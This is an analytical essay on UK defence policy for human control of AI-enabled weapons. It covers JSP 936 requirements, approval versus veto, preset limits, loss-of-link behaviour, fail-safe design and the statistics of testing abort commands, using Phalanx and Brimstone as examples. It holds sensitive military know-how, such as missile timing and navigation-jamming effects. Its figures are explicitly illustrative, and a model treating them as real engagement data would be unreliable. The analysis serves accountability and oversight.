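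On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to continue their talks, but without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), Russia had blocked formal negotiations, and the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

Britain does not appear to have published a position on the decision by early December. Its earlier papers suggest that it would prefer a text that explains existing law to a new ban. Such a text could include a deactivation clause, especially if an automatic mechanism could satisfy it. Until Britain accepts such a clause and writes it into its own rules, the Geneva talks do not change what a British project team has to build.

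## Deciding how humans will control a weapon

The Ministry's rules let a team field a weapon that nobody can call off, if people control it in some other way. The team therefore has to decide early who will control what, when and how. Adding controls later is expensive, because a finished weapon may have no room for a radio link and no operator with time to watch it.

JSP 936 requires the team to work out a form of control, write it down and review it when circumstances change. The policy does not prescribe a particular form.

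### Putting the control in writing

The Ministry of Defence requires a statement of human involvement for every agreed context of use, and each statement must also show who is ultimately accountable. The armed patrol drone might have three contexts: watching boats with its missile disabled, patrolling a closed zone at night, and patrolling a channel that ferries use. The team might rely on preset limits in the closed zone but require an officer to approve every shot in the channel.

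The statement is compulsory, but the team decides how finely to divide the contexts. If the team wrote a single entry for "protection of the base", the statement would not distinguish an empty zone from a ferry route. The requirement also does not specify who has to agree the contexts, so a reviewer should ask who agreed them and whether that person knew about the ferry route.

The team must then analyse which functions it has allocated to people and which to the AI. These functions might include detecting a boat, identifying it, choosing it as a target, firing and calling off the attack. The analysis must cover every mode and level of autonomy. The Ministry's scale, which UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023) reproduces, has five levels, ranging from a person operating everything to the system making independent decisions within goals that people have defined. If the drone's operator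 can switch between three of these levels, the team must analyse three allocations.

JSP 936 gives four purposes for this work. The work must provide evidence that the system complies with the ethical principles, and support safety cases and legal reviews with evidence. It must help the team understand what people contribute to safety, performance, resilience and preventing bias. It must ensure that humans remain "accountable for, and in control of, the effects of the system".

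Those last words are among the directive's best arguments for a stop control, because an officer who can only watch while the drone attacks a ferry is hardly in control of the effects. However, the Ministry of Defence uses the phrase to explain what having no "accountability gap" means, and a team could reply that the officer controlled the effects when she set the patrol zone. The directive also does not list functions that every team must allocate. If a team never lists "calling off an attack" as a function, its analysis can look complete even though nobody can call one off.

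Operators are the most likely to notice such an omission. The Ministry requires teams to involve users in developing and testing a system, including after software updates and AI retraining. For military equipment, teams must also follow JSP 912, the Ministry's process for fitting equipment to the people who use it. But according to a footnote in JSP 936, JSP 912 and its supporting guides do not specifically address AI, so a team can follow the process and still find no advice in it on how long a person needs to check a machine's choice of target.

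Teams must re-examine human control when a weapon's context of use changes, but they can easily overlook this duty when the enemy causes the change. If an enemy buys faster missiles, a ship's crew may no longer have enough time to intervene, even though their own equipment and orders have not changed. The directive does not clearly treat this as a new context, but a careful team would treat it as one.

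Footnote 7 of JSP 936 requires human involvement to achieve meaningful human control. The team therefore has to show that a person's role makes a difference, as well as that the role exists, so even a thorough description of who does what may not be enough.

### Approval, veto and preset limits

The 2022 policy offers live supervision as the alternative to preset parameters. This supervision can work in two quite different ways, depending on what happens if the supervisor does nothing.

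When each attack requires approval, the weapon cannot fire until a person agrees. Engineers often call this having a "human in the loop". Suppose the armed drone finds a boat and sends a picture of it to an officer. She can prevent the attack by not answering, and if the radio fails, the drone holds its fire. But once she approves, she may no longer be able to stop the attack. If the missile takes 20 seconds to arrive and she sees children on deck after ten, she can divert it only if she has a separate abort command and the missile can respond to it.

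With a veto, the drone announces its target and attacks unless the officer objects, an arrangement often called a "human on the loop". She can stop the attack before launch, or until impact if the missile accepts an abort command. Her silence counts as consent, so the drone attacks even if she is looking at another screen. It also attacks if her radio has failed, unless the team has programmed it to hold fire when it loses contact.

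If people control the drone only through preset parameters, they cannot stop an attack after launch, even if the drone mistakes a ferry for a hostile boat inside the zone.

A team can combine these forms. For example, the drone could attack only inside a marked zone, ask for approval there, and accept an abort command after launch. Approval is usually the strictest way to prevent a wrong attack, but an officer who receives 200 requests a night may approve them by habit. A well-drawn zone with no civilian traffic, by contrast, could protect every ferry.

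Both approval and a veto depend on the officer knowing what is going on. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the computer scientist Muffy Calder told the Lords committee on AI in weapons that control in software includes situational awareness as well as decision-making. The same is true of human control. An officer who sees only a red square marked "hostile" can press a button, but she is relying on the machine's classification rather than her own judgement. To judge for herself, she needs the information behind the label and enough time to examine it.

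### How much time a ship's crew would have

The Ministry of Defence's main argument against requiring live supervision is that a human may be too slow. Its 2022 policy gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. The ship may need defences that detect the threat and open fire "faster than a human could react".

The Ministry gave no timings, but a rough calculation shows when the argument holds. A missile that flies just above the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is quite close. The distance at which a ship's radar can first see it is roughly

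d ≈ 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂),

where d is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. Each square root gives the distance from that height to the horizon, and the factor of 4.12 allows for the slight bending of radar waves around the Earth.

With a radar at 30 metres and a missile at 5 metres, the distance is 4.12 × (5.48 + 2.24), or about 32 kilometres. A missile travelling at 0.3 kilometres per second, a little below the speed of sound, would cover this in about 107 seconds. At 1.7 kilometres per second, or about Mach 5, it would take about 19 seconds.

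The crew cannot spend all that time deciding. Suppose the radar and its software need six seconds to confirm that the object is real and work out its course. Suppose the ship also has to fire at least eight seconds before the missile would hit, so that its interceptor can get far enough out. These 14 seconds leave the crew 93 seconds to decide about the slower missile but only five for the faster one.

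An officer with 93 seconds could check whether a friendly aircraft was due, look at a second sensor and consult a colleague, but with five seconds she could only read the alert and perhaps press the veto button. If two missiles came over the horizon together, or tracking took 11 seconds instead of six, she would have no useful time. The button would still work, but she could not make an informed decision to use it.

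By the same calculation, if an officer needs ten seconds to judge a target, the ship needs 24 seconds in total. A distance of 32 kilometres allows that much time only against missiles slower than about 1.3 kilometres per second, or nearly four times the speed of sound.

These figures are illustrative. Real tracking and interception times depend on the ship, the weather and the weapon. Mach 5 at a height of 5 metres is an extreme case because the dense air at that height heats and slows a missile. Many hypersonic missiles fly much higher for most of their journey. A missile at an altitude of 20 kilometres would rise above the radar horizon about 600 kilometres from the ship, nearly six minutes away at Mach 5, although the radar might not be powerful enough to detect it at that range.

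The crew can also gain time by putting a radar higher. A helicopter's radar at 500 metres could detect the sea-skimming missile about 101 kilometres away. If the helicopter hovered near the ship and passed on its data at once, the officer would have 46 seconds instead of five.

| | Slower missile, ship's radar | Hypersonic missile, ship's radar | Hypersonic missile, helicopter's radar |
|---|---|---|---|
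| Missile speed | 0.3 km/s | 1.7 km/s | 1.7 km/s |
| Distance when first visible | 32 km | 32 km | 101 km |
| Time until impact | 107 s | 19 s | 60 s |
| Time left for a person to decide | 93 s | 5 s | 46 s |

In the cover note to JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence expects teams to be able to achieve meaningful human control by modifying either the system itself or the wider "system of systems" around it. A team that reports "no time for a human decision" should therefore also report whether another sensor, such as one on the helicopter, or a warning from another ship would provide some. The team may have good reasons to say no, since a helicopter cannot stay up all day and the data link might fail.

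The Ministry's 2022 policy says constant supervision could be an "unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". It does not claim that such supervision leads to deaths, but on a warship, poor performance could easily be fatal. If the defences have to wait for approval and the officer needs ten seconds to decide but has only five, the incoming missile may kill members of the crew. A rule that a person must approve every shot would put sailors in danger without giving anyone a real choice.

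This is a strong argument against compulsory approval but a much weaker one against a veto. If the ship fires by default, an officer who says nothing does not delay the shot. A veto still carries some risk, because she might panic and cancel a shot at a real missile. The team also should not count a five-second veto as the source of human control. That control has to come from elsewhere, such as the decision to allow automatic fire and the rules for what counts as a threat.

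### How a crew starts and stops the Phalanx gun

The Royal Navy already has a weapon that works this way. Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun that defends a ship at close range and can fire up to 4,500 rounds a minute. The Ministry of Defence's *More Phalanx systems for Royal Navy* describes it as both "fully automatic" and working under a trained operator. These descriptions are compatible because the operator decides whether the gun may fire by itself but need not approve each burst.

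American ships carry the same gun, and their crews control it from a panel near the mounting or one in the ship's combat information centre. The gun has two main modes. In automatic mode, its computer searches for targets, tracks them, identifies threats, opens fire and assesses whether it has destroyed them. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, but the operator must fire the gun. Royal Navy drills may differ in detail.

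The crew enables automatic fire by selecting automatic mode, and they can halt it in several ways. The operator can use a manual override to disengage from a target while the gun stays on. The crew can also return the gun to manual mode, which in effect deactivates one of its functions, the ability to fire unprompted. They could also switch the whole system off.

An operator has little time to use the override during an attack by a very fast missile. If the gun opened fire at a range of two kilometres, a missile travelling at 1.7 kilometres per second would arrive in little more than a second. Even against a slower target, the gun could fire another 150 rounds in the two seconds an operator might take to react.

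But an override is meant to stop mistakes, and many of the things a crew would most regret shooting at are slow. A friendly helicopter flying at 70 metres per second would take nearly two minutes to travel from ten kilometres away to two. If the gun began to treat it as a threat, an alert operator would have time to intervene, even if a veto would be only nominal against a hypersonic missile. A team should therefore work out how long an operator would have to intervene in likely mistakes as well as in real attacks.

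The Ministry has used Phalanx to explain what context-appropriate human involvement means, but its explanation did not rely on the override. James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement, told the Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee in September 2023 that the crucial point was that the gun "has to be switched on". A commanding officer does this after judging that the threat justifies it. Cartlidge said the gun would be fully autonomous if it could switch itself on and attack. Paul Lincoln, then the department's Second Permanent Secretary, added that people had programmed the scenarios in which the gun would operate.

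By this reasoning, Phalanx would still comply if its designers removed the override. Cartlidge also compared the gun to an anti-tank mine, which an event sets off after soldiers have laid it, with "no direct human interaction" at that point. Lincoln mentioned that British forces put signs around minefields and have rules for using them. Nobody approves or vetoes the explosion, so all the human control comes from the mine's design and the decisions about where to lay it and whom to warn.

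Phalanx is a limited precedent for weapons that use modern AI. It follows pre-programmed scenarios, so it is closer to what JSP 936 describes as an automated system than an autonomous one. An officer who switches it on can know fairly well what she is permitting. If she launches a drone trained on thousands of photographs to recognise hostile boats, she knows less about what it will attack, so deciding to launch it gives her less control over the result. The Bishop of Coventry raised this difficulty at the same hearing, suggesting that AI would make the relationship between operator and weapon far more complex. Lincoln replied with the Ministry's usual point that humans are involved throughout a weapon's life.

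The time argument does not easily apply to the drone either. A fast boat at 20 metres per second takes more than four minutes to cover five kilometres, which is long enough for an officer to look at a picture and decide. The team might still prefer preset limits because an enemy could jam the radio, but it would have to make that case separately rather than just cite Phalanx.

Lord Fairfax asked the witnesses whether defensive AI might be more acceptable than offensive AI. Cartlidge answered that every weapon must comply with the same law, and Lincoln warned against a "binary conclusion". The same law does apply to both, but in practice a missile defence system often has less time to respond and fewer civilians nearby than a weapon that searches for targets. Both differences affect how much live control is appropriate.

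### The dispute over "context-appropriate"

The Ministry can describe human involvement as "context-appropriate" whether an officer approves each shot, a captain switches on a gun, or soldiers fence off a minefield. Critics have asked whether such a flexible term excludes anything.

In a statement carried by Article 36's *New UK government position on autonomous weapons*, members of the UK Stop Killer Robots campaign initially called it significant that the government recognised a line that machines should not cross, but they thought the policy lacked detail. In September 2022 the government promised "further elaboration of the concept" in a parliamentary answer that Parallel Parliament reproduces.

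In the summary of its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, the Lords committee accepted that the right level of human control depends on the system's design, the aims of the mission and the place of use. To judge whether control is sufficient, the Ministry would have to consider how transparent the system is, how well its operators have trained, and when, where and for how long they use it. The committee still thought it important for the Ministry to make that judgement and set a minimum level of human involvement. It recommended human control at every stage of a weapon's life and considered this particularly important when the weapon selects and attacks targets.

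The UK Government replied in February 2024 that it was already committed to meaningful human control throughout a system's life. It defended the term "context-appropriate" by citing the vast range of uses for AI in defence. The type and timing of human involvement would depend on factors such as the system's purpose, its surroundings, the threat and the risks of its behaviour. A battle at sea or a high-speed air defence system might justify more autonomy than a crowded city would.

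This is a sensible list, and the ship calculation supports the air defence example. But the reply sets no minimum level of human involvement and does not address the committee's special concern with the moment of attack. The Government could have set a flexible minimum, such as requiring any team that relies on a veto to show that its operators have time to use it. This rule would work equally well for a warship and a patrol drone, although their operators would have different amounts of time.

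The Government also described the link between involvement and control inconsistently. One paragraph of the reply says that meaningful human control "must always be considered" across a system's life, but a team could consider it and then decide against it. Two months later, in a debate published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), the Government assured peers that the Ministry would always have context-appropriate involvement "and, therefore, meaningful human control". Here the Government assumed that involvement leads to control, which a team ought to prove. Footnote 7 of JSP 936, published that November, is better than either statement because it requires involvement that achieves control.

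In *Proceed in Harmony* (2024), Drone Wars UK, which campaigns on military drones and AI, called the Government's reply "a public relations document" with little new in it, though it welcomed the news that more concrete instructions were on the way. The group was harsher in *Killing By Code*, a later post about companies with contracts for AI targeting software, where human oversight of the software's suggestions raises its own problems. The post called the policy on human involvement "vague to the point of meaninglessness" and said that nobody could know how it would work in practice.

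Calling the term meaningless goes too far. The term excludes a weapon that activates itself and chooses its own targets, and JSP 936 has since added compulsory steps that a reviewer can check. A team breaks the directive if it lacks a written statement of control for each context or an analysis of who performs each function, unless it has properly tailored the requirement.

Drone Wars UK makes a stronger case about how the policy works in practice. Two competent teams could follow every step for the same armed drone, and one could give an officer a veto while the other relied on a marked zone. An outsider couldn't tell from the published wording which team was wrong. The result depends on the judgement of the people who approve the project, and the public rarely sees their reasons.

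A reviewer can make the term more exact by asking the team to identify, for each context of use, the last moment at which a particular person could still prevent a wrong attack, and what that person would know by then. For the drone in the ferry channel, that person might be an officer with a clear picture and two minutes to study it. For a ship facing hypersonic missiles, the last moment might be when the captain allowed automatic fire, an hour before anything appeared on the radar.

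## Setting limits and failure behaviour before use

Once nobody can intervene in an attack, only the limits and responses built into the weapon can stop a mistake. JSP 936 sets technical requirements for these. None of them mentions a stop control, but several serve part of the same purpose, and the Ministry's safety process can make a stop control compulsory for a particular project.

### Conditions in which the AI works

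The requirements start from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which an AI component is designed to work and tests have shown that it works acceptably. For the patrol drone's boat-recognition software, the ODD might be daylight, waves below one metre, visibility of at least five kilometres, and the types of boat that use the bay. The team must define the approved ODD clearly and explain the operating context to the operators and whoever owns the risk.

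An ODD covers conditions such as weather as well as location, so fog may put the drone outside its ODD even in the middle of its patrol zone. The Ministry of Defence warns that AI cannot be expected to be reliable outside its ODD and may still make errors inside it.

Teams that buy civilian technology must also identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the product was built for and those of military use. They must test how far its performance drops in military conditions. For example, a drone designed for coastguards may never have operated under radio jamming or filmed a boat painted to fool its camera.

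### Limits in space, time and function

JSP 936 requires teams to have measures that "constrain or bound" the system's behaviour in space, time or function. A functional limit, for example, might prevent the armed drone from firing at any boat longer than 20 metres. That would protect most ferries even if the software mistook one for an intruder, as long as the drone measured the ferry's length correctly.

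Some limit is therefore compulsory. This goes further than the 2022 policy, under which preset parameters are only one way to control a weapon. But the team decides which limits to use and how tight to make them. A drone allowed to roam a whole coastline for 12 hours would have limits in both space and time, but they would protect very few people.

The Ministry says it requires limits because they make risks easier to quantify. Suppose four fishing boats an hour cross the drone's zone, and the software mistakes one boat in 1,000 for an attacker. In a two-hour patrol the drone meets eight boats, so the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.8 per cent. In a 20-hour patrol it meets 80 boats, and the chance is about 7.7 per cent. Without a zone or a time limit, the team could not calculate this chance because it would not know how many boats the drone might meet.

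### A munition that loses its radio link

Limits matter most when a weapon is out of contact. Suppose an operator guides a small munition by radio. It flies at 30 metres per second, has enough power for 20 minutes, and loses its link just after launch. The furthest it can travel is its speed multiplied by the time it keeps flying:

30 m/s × 1,200 s = 36,000 m, or 36 kilometres.

If the team has programmed a system moving at 30 metres per second to end its mission after 60 seconds without contact, it can travel only 1.8 kilometres in that time. A shorter time limit reduces the area the system could reach by a greater proportion than the distance, because the area of a circle depends on the square of its radius.

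| Time limit after losing the link | Furthest distance | Area within reach |
|---|---|---|
| None (20 minutes of power) | 36 km | 4,070 km² |
| 5 minutes | 9 km | 254 km² |
| 60 seconds | 1.8 km | 10 km² |
| 10 seconds | 0.3 km | 0.3 km² |

These figures assume still air. A tailwind of 10 metres per second would increase the 1.8 kilometres to 2.4. The munition also takes time to detect that it has lost contact. If its timer starts only after ten seconds without a signal, the munition can travel another 300 metres in still air.

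A very short limit can also end a mission unnecessarily. For example, a munition with a ten-second limit would abandon its mission if a hill blocked contact for 15 seconds, even though its operator could have continued it once contact returned.

The team must also decide what "end its mission" means. A munition that flies home may pass over people for many more minutes, and one that destroys itself after exactly 60 seconds may do so above a house. The team could also forbid new attacks from the moment the link fails. The munition might still crash on somebody, but it could not choose a target while out of contact.

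A boundary adds protection in a particular direction. Suppose the munition loses its link one kilometre from the edge of its permitted zone while heading straight for a village that begins 300 metres beyond the edge. The 60-second limit alone could let it travel 500 metres into the village, but a boundary would make it turn back at the edge, after about 33 seconds.

However, the munition cannot turn on the spot. The radius of a level turn is v²/(g tan φ), where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 30 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is about 92 metres. If the munition takes two seconds to detect that it has crossed the line, it travels another 60 metres. It would therefore overshoot the line by about 150 metres and miss the village by the same distance. A boundary drawn along the edge of the village would leave no room for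 the turn.

A boundary works only if the munition can locate itself accurately. If an enemy jams its satellite navigation, it may have to estimate its position from its own motion sensors, and the error grows with time. If the error grew by five metres every second, it would use up the 150-metre margin in 30 seconds and could reach six kilometres after 20 minutes. An enemy might also broadcast false navigation signals, so that the munition flies over the village while its computer calculates that it is still inside the zone.

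The 60-second limit would still work in both cases because it needs only a clock. But the countdown starts when the radio link fails, so the limit offers no protection if the munition loses navigation while the radio still works. The team could add a rule that the munition must abandon its attack whenever the possible error in its position exceeds the safety margin.

### Unfamiliar inputs and failures

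JSP 936 requires teams to define and demonstrate an "appropriate response" to inputs that the AI was not designed to handle but that they can reasonably expect. They must also demonstrate that the AI behaves safely when it receives inputs from outside its ODD. For example, the team might decide that the patrol drone should stop choosing boats to follow when fog reduces visibility below five kilometres, and then show in trials that it does so.

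The requirement to demonstrate safe behaviour has no exception for unexpected inputs, but the Ministry of Defence accepts elsewhere in the directive that a team is unlikely to identify every input outside the intended design. The sensible reading is that a team should test those it can foresee and make the drone respond cautiously to the rest.

That cautious response depends on the drone detecting that something is wrong. Recognition software can assign a high confidence score to its classification of an object unlike anything in its training data. In fog, a separate visibility sensor would be a more reliable trigger than that score.

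Teams must also analyse the effects of reasonable failure modes and design protection against them where possible. Where they cannot, they must tell the risk owner about the remaining risk. They must also consider failures that spread from one system to another. For example, if the base's radar wrongly labels a fishing boat as hostile and sends the label to three drones, all three may follow it, and an officer might mistake this for independent confirmation that the boat is hostile.

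Safeguards can also fail together. A jammer might block both the munition's radio and its satellite navigation, so a team that relied on the boundary whenever the radio link failed could lose both protections at once. A team that analysed each failure separately would miss this. JSP 936 requires teams to "consider" such effects, but leaves them to decide how many combinations to examine.

### Brimstone's search area and its laser

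The British Brimstone missile has used preset limits for two decades. The Royal Air Force (RAF) brought it into service in 2005 to destroy armoured vehicles from fast jets. It was a "fire and forget" weapon, meaning the crew did not guide it after launch.

Squadron Leader Jim Mulholland's *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (2006) lists the settings for each launch, including the target's position, the points where the missile would start and stop searching, and the point where it would destroy itself. After launch, the missile flew to the search area and used its radar to detect and classify vehicles. If it found no target, it continued to the self-destruct point. CSIS, an American think tank, describes the search area as a "kill box".

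The self-destruct setting dealt with a missile that found no target, but not with one that mistook something else for a target, such as a civilian lorry that looked like a military vehicle on radar. The crew apparently could not call the missile off either, since Mulholland listed a data link only as a possible future improvement.

Brimstone was designed during the Cold War for use against armoured formations, according to the RAF Museum's *MBDA Brimstone*. In Afghanistan, the RAF could not count on a search area containing few civilian vehicles, as one full of advancing tanks might. In May 2008 it issued an urgent requirement for a new seeker, the part of the missile that finds the target. Army Technology reports that this was meant to put a person "in the loop" and reduce the risk of collateral damage. Hawser, in *Fire and Brimstone*, adds that the RAF needed a missile it could fire in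 confined or urban areas.

The new version, Dual Mode Brimstone, can home in on reflected laser light as well as use its radar. A person points the laser at a particular vehicle, so the person rather than the missile chooses the target. In principle, that person can also steer the missile away by moving the laser spot to empty ground. But the missile switches to radar as it gets close, according to Hawser, so moving the spot late may have no effect.

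The RAF Museum dates the missile's first operational use to 2009, more than three years after it became fully operational and only after the laser upgrade. The urgent requirement suggests that the RAF was worried about what a fire-and-forget missile might hit when civilians were nearby, though there may have been other reasons for the delay. Poor accuracy does not explain it, since 21 of the 22 missiles fired in the RAF's trials hit.

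The upgrade kept the older way of working. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Automation in Military Operations* (2022) records that crews can program the dual-mode missile to search a specific area and strike vehicles there. The manufacturer's data sheet, MBDA's *Brimstone* (2018), lists fire-and-forget as one of three modes and recommends the operator's involvement for "restrictive rules of engagement". British forces can therefore choose how to control the same missile, but they gained that choice only through a requirement for a specific war.

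### How a stop control can become compulsory

Teams can reach a similar result through the safety process, before a war exposes the problem. If the compulsory hazard analysis finds that AI has introduced a new hazard, the team must report it to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system. They then deal with each hazard through "derived requirements", which come from analysing the design rather than from the customer's original list.

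Suppose the armed patrol drone's analysts find that its software sometimes mistakes fishing rods for gun barrels. They report the hazard to the system's safety engineers, who conclude that an officer needs a way to call off an attack. The engineers write a derived requirement: "The operator shall be able to divert the missile into open water until three seconds before impact." If the Ministry includes this in the contract, the supplier must provide a stop control for this drone, although JSP 936 doesn't mention one.

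JSP 936 directs teams to follow two defence standards where appropriate, and these provide the detailed procedure. Part 1 of the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), known as Defence Standard 00-056, covers the safety of whole systems. It places requirements on contractors, using "shall" for those that are compulsory. Contractors must find hazards, choose ways to reduce them, turn those choices into derived requirements and produce evidence that the system meets each one. No clause in Part 1 requires a safe state or an emergency stop.

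Several of its clauses would help the drone's analysts. Contractors must consider the unwanted effects of normal functions as well as faults. A drone that follows the wrong boat, for example, may be working as designed. Contractors must also look for observable signs that could trigger a protective response, such as a lost link or a growing error in position. If a control has an explicit safety function, the contractor must set a minimum standard of reliability for it, and the drone's abort command would have to meet that standard.

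The standard gives an order of preference for reducing hazards, which does not always favour a stop control:

| Preference | Method | Example for the armed drone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the hazard | Remove the missile |
| 2 | Substitute something safer | Carry a warning flare instead |
| 3 | Engineering controls | Block firing outside a marked zone |
| 4 | Administrative controls | Ban flights when the fishing fleet is out |
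| 5 | Protective clothing and equipment | Of little use to a fishing crew |
| 6 | Monitoring and corrective action | Have an officer watch for mistakes |

An abort command is hard to place in a single row because the device is an engineering control but works only if an officer is monitoring the attack. The standard calls for a combination of methods, so a marked zone need not replace the command, even though a contractor could argue that the zone ranks higher because it needs nobody's attention.

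The best argument for including both is the Ministry's general duty to reduce risks to life until they are "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the guidance that the standard adopts, some risks are tolerable only if the cost of reducing them further would be grossly disproportionate. If an abort command would add one per cent to the price of the drone and could plausibly save a fishing crew, the team would struggle to justify leaving it out. Leaving it out would be easier to justify if the command doubled the price of a disposable munition and the enemy could easily jam it. In practice, the duty comes close to the qualified stop requirement that the 2022 policy lacks.

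It still protects less reliably than a general rule. If the analysts never notice the problem with fishing rods, nobody will write the requirement. The safety engineers may notice it and choose a flight ban instead. The Ministry can also agree to remove or change clauses of the standard for a particular contract. Only an accountable person on the Ministry's side can decide whether the remaining risk is low enough.

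A contractor can also start from policy instead of a hazard. In the guidance in Part 2 of *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), the Ministry of Defence expects contractors to derive safety requirements from its policies. For example, a contractor could turn the duty to achieve meaningful human control into a requirement for a specific abort function. That requirement then becomes part of what the Ministry calls the basis for testing and assessing the system's safety.

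Software has its own standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety of Programmable Elements (PE) in Defence Systems* (2021), or Defence Standard 00-055. The ministry's code of practice for munitions, *Software and Programmable Hardware* (2026), lists the standard's six safety objectives. For example, suppliers must identify and mitigate hazardous software behaviour and address the safety consequences of software that adapts. None of the six mentions a safe state or an emergency stop, so a requirement for either would have to be based on the hazards of the particular project.

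The software standard also matters because a stop control usually depends on software. A programming error could make the drone ignore the abort command, perhaps only when two messages arrive at once. The code of practice warns that testing cannot prove that a program has no errors, because most programs are too complex to test completely. It calls a rigorous development process the "only viable method" of mitigating the hazards that such errors create in munitions. Careful development is the best way to prevent errors, but a stop control can limit the damage from an undetected one, especially if the control runs on separate hardware.

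### When stopping is itself dangerous

Where a team can reasonably expect a system to leave its ODD, JSP 936 requires "careful consideration" of how the system should behave when it fails. The directive gives the examples of failing safe, which means moving to a harmless state, and failing operational, which means continuing to work. It does not recommend one over the other.

Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority has a firmer rule, though it covers a narrower field. It requires safety-critical systems to be "fail-safe", so that a single failure does not lead to an unsafe condition. The equipment need not switch off to meet this requirement. If an aircraft's main flight computer fails, the safe result may be for a second computer to take over.

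An aircraft in flight has no harmless "off" position, so the team needs to choose a response for each function rather than for the whole machine. For the armed patrol drone, the choices might be:

| Function | Response to a fault | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Switch to a backup | Without control, the drone would crash |
| Navigation | Use motion sensors and head for open water | The drone still has to get away from people |
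| Choosing targets | Stop | The drone can fly safely without a target |
| Firing the missile | Lock the missile | An accidental launch could kill somebody |

An enemy can exploit a fail-safe response. If a munition dives into the sea after 60 seconds of jamming, a cheap jammer may defeat an expensive attack. If the team extended the limit to five minutes, the munition could reach 25 times the area without contact. The team could instead let it continue only against a target that the operator had approved before the link failed. That would make jamming less useful to the enemy without letting the munition select new targets on its own.

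The right response to a fault in a ship's defences may depend on where the ship is. Suppose a fault in an automatic gun creates a one-in-1,000 chance that it will shoot down a friendly helicopter with ten people aboard in the next hour. Leaving the gun on would add 0.01 expected deaths (0.001 × 10). If the ship is in a war zone with a one-in-ten chance of a missile attack during that hour, and 20 more sailors would die in an attack with the gun off, switching it off would add two expected deaths (0.1 × 20), 200 times as many.

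In a home port, the chance of an attack might be one in a million. Switching off the gun would then result in only 0.00002 expected deaths, and leaving it on would result in 500 times as many. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a designer could not sensibly choose one automatic response for both places.

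## Gathering evidence and getting approval

Before a system enters use, somebody outside the project team has to accept the system's limits and failure responses. JSP 936 bases the seniority of that person on the system's level of ethical risk. Part 1 does not make approval conditional on proof that a person can stop the system. A stop control affects the decision only if the team lists one among its safeguards, and even then the approving official may be relying on a control that nobody has tested.

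### Rating the risk

The Ministry of Defence requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of a project, and again whenever changes to its scope or outputs suggest the risk has changed. The assessment covers the five ethical principles and the harm the system could do. The team must then give each use of the AI an overall rating. The patrol drone would need one rating for watching boats while unarmed and another for attacking them.

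The rating should combine impact, meaning how bad an outcome would be, with likelihood. It has five levels, which determine who approves the project:

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body for the whole of defence, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments |
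| Moderate or minor | The organisation responsible for the project, which may delegate the decision |

The Second Permanent Secretary is a senior civil servant. A project may need more senior approval because of its ethical rating than its price alone would require. For example, a drone that costs a few thousand pounds would normally need only local approval, but it might need approval from ministers if it could kill a fishing crew.

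Part 1 does not explain what makes a risk "moderate" or "severe". The method for rating risks is in a toolkit in Part 2, which the public cannot read, so an outsider who learned that an armed drone had a moderate rating could not check whether the team had applied the method correctly.

JSP 936 calls for "special attention" to AI used for kinetic effects, meaning physical force such as gunfire or explosions, and to AI used in novel and contentious applications. Teams must refer these projects to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit "where the level of ethical risk warrants top-level departmental ownership". It is unclear whether that condition applies to weapons or only to other projects. If it applies to weapons, an armed drone with a moderate rating could be approved without the unit seeing it. The Ministry of Defence's 2025 report on responsible AI seemed to favour this reading, since it stated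 only that novel, contentious or higher-risk projects "may" need approval at very senior levels.

### Credit for safeguards that nobody has tested

The level of approval should depend on residual risk, which the Ministry of Defence defines as the severity of a risk if the controls on it are "in place and working as intended".

Suppose the armed drone attacks automatically unless an officer calls it off. It meets 1,000 civilian boats a year and mistakes one in 1,000 for an attacker, so without an abort command it would attack one civilian boat a year on average. If the team adds the command and assumes that it always works, the expected number falls to zero. Killing a crew would be just as bad, but it now looks so unlikely that the decision might stay with the organisation that wants the drone instead of going to the Second Permanent Secretary.

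The first assessment takes place when the abort command is only a plan and cannot yet be tested. A change to the project's "scope or outputs" triggers a new assessment, but it is not obvious that the command failing its later trials would count as such a change. A careful team would reassess the risk anyway, because JSP 936 separately requires teams to manage risk throughout a system's life.

A low rating could also reduce testing. Teams must demonstrate an AI component's performance with confidence that matches the risk of failure. If they use the residual rating to measure that risk, assuming that the abort command works leads them to do less of the testing that might show that it doesn't.

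The Ministry still has good reasons to consider residual risk, the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Almost any missile would be catastrophic without its safeguards, so a rating that ignored them would send every weapon to ministers, and making a weapon safer would not help teams in the approval process. A better method would count each safeguard only as far as the trial evidence supports it. Organisations could adopt this method now, because using residual risk is recommended ("should") rather than required ("must").

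### How many trials are enough

Suppose the team tries the abort command n times and it works every time. If the command's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a perfect run is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives

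p ≈ 3/n.

The 95 per cent upper bound on a command's failure rate is 1 per cent after 300 trials without a failure, and 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A command that failed more often than the bound would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every trial. The real failure rate may be much lower, but the trials alone can't show that.

For the drone that would otherwise attack one civilian boat a year, the bounds work out as follows:

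| Evidence for the abort command | Highest plausible failure rate | Attacks on civilian boats at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| The team assumes it works | 0% | None |
| 3,000 trials, no failures | 0.1% | One in 1,000 years |
| 300 trials, no failures | 1% | One in 100 years |
| 30 trials, no failures | 10% | One in 10 years |
| No trials | 100% | One a year |

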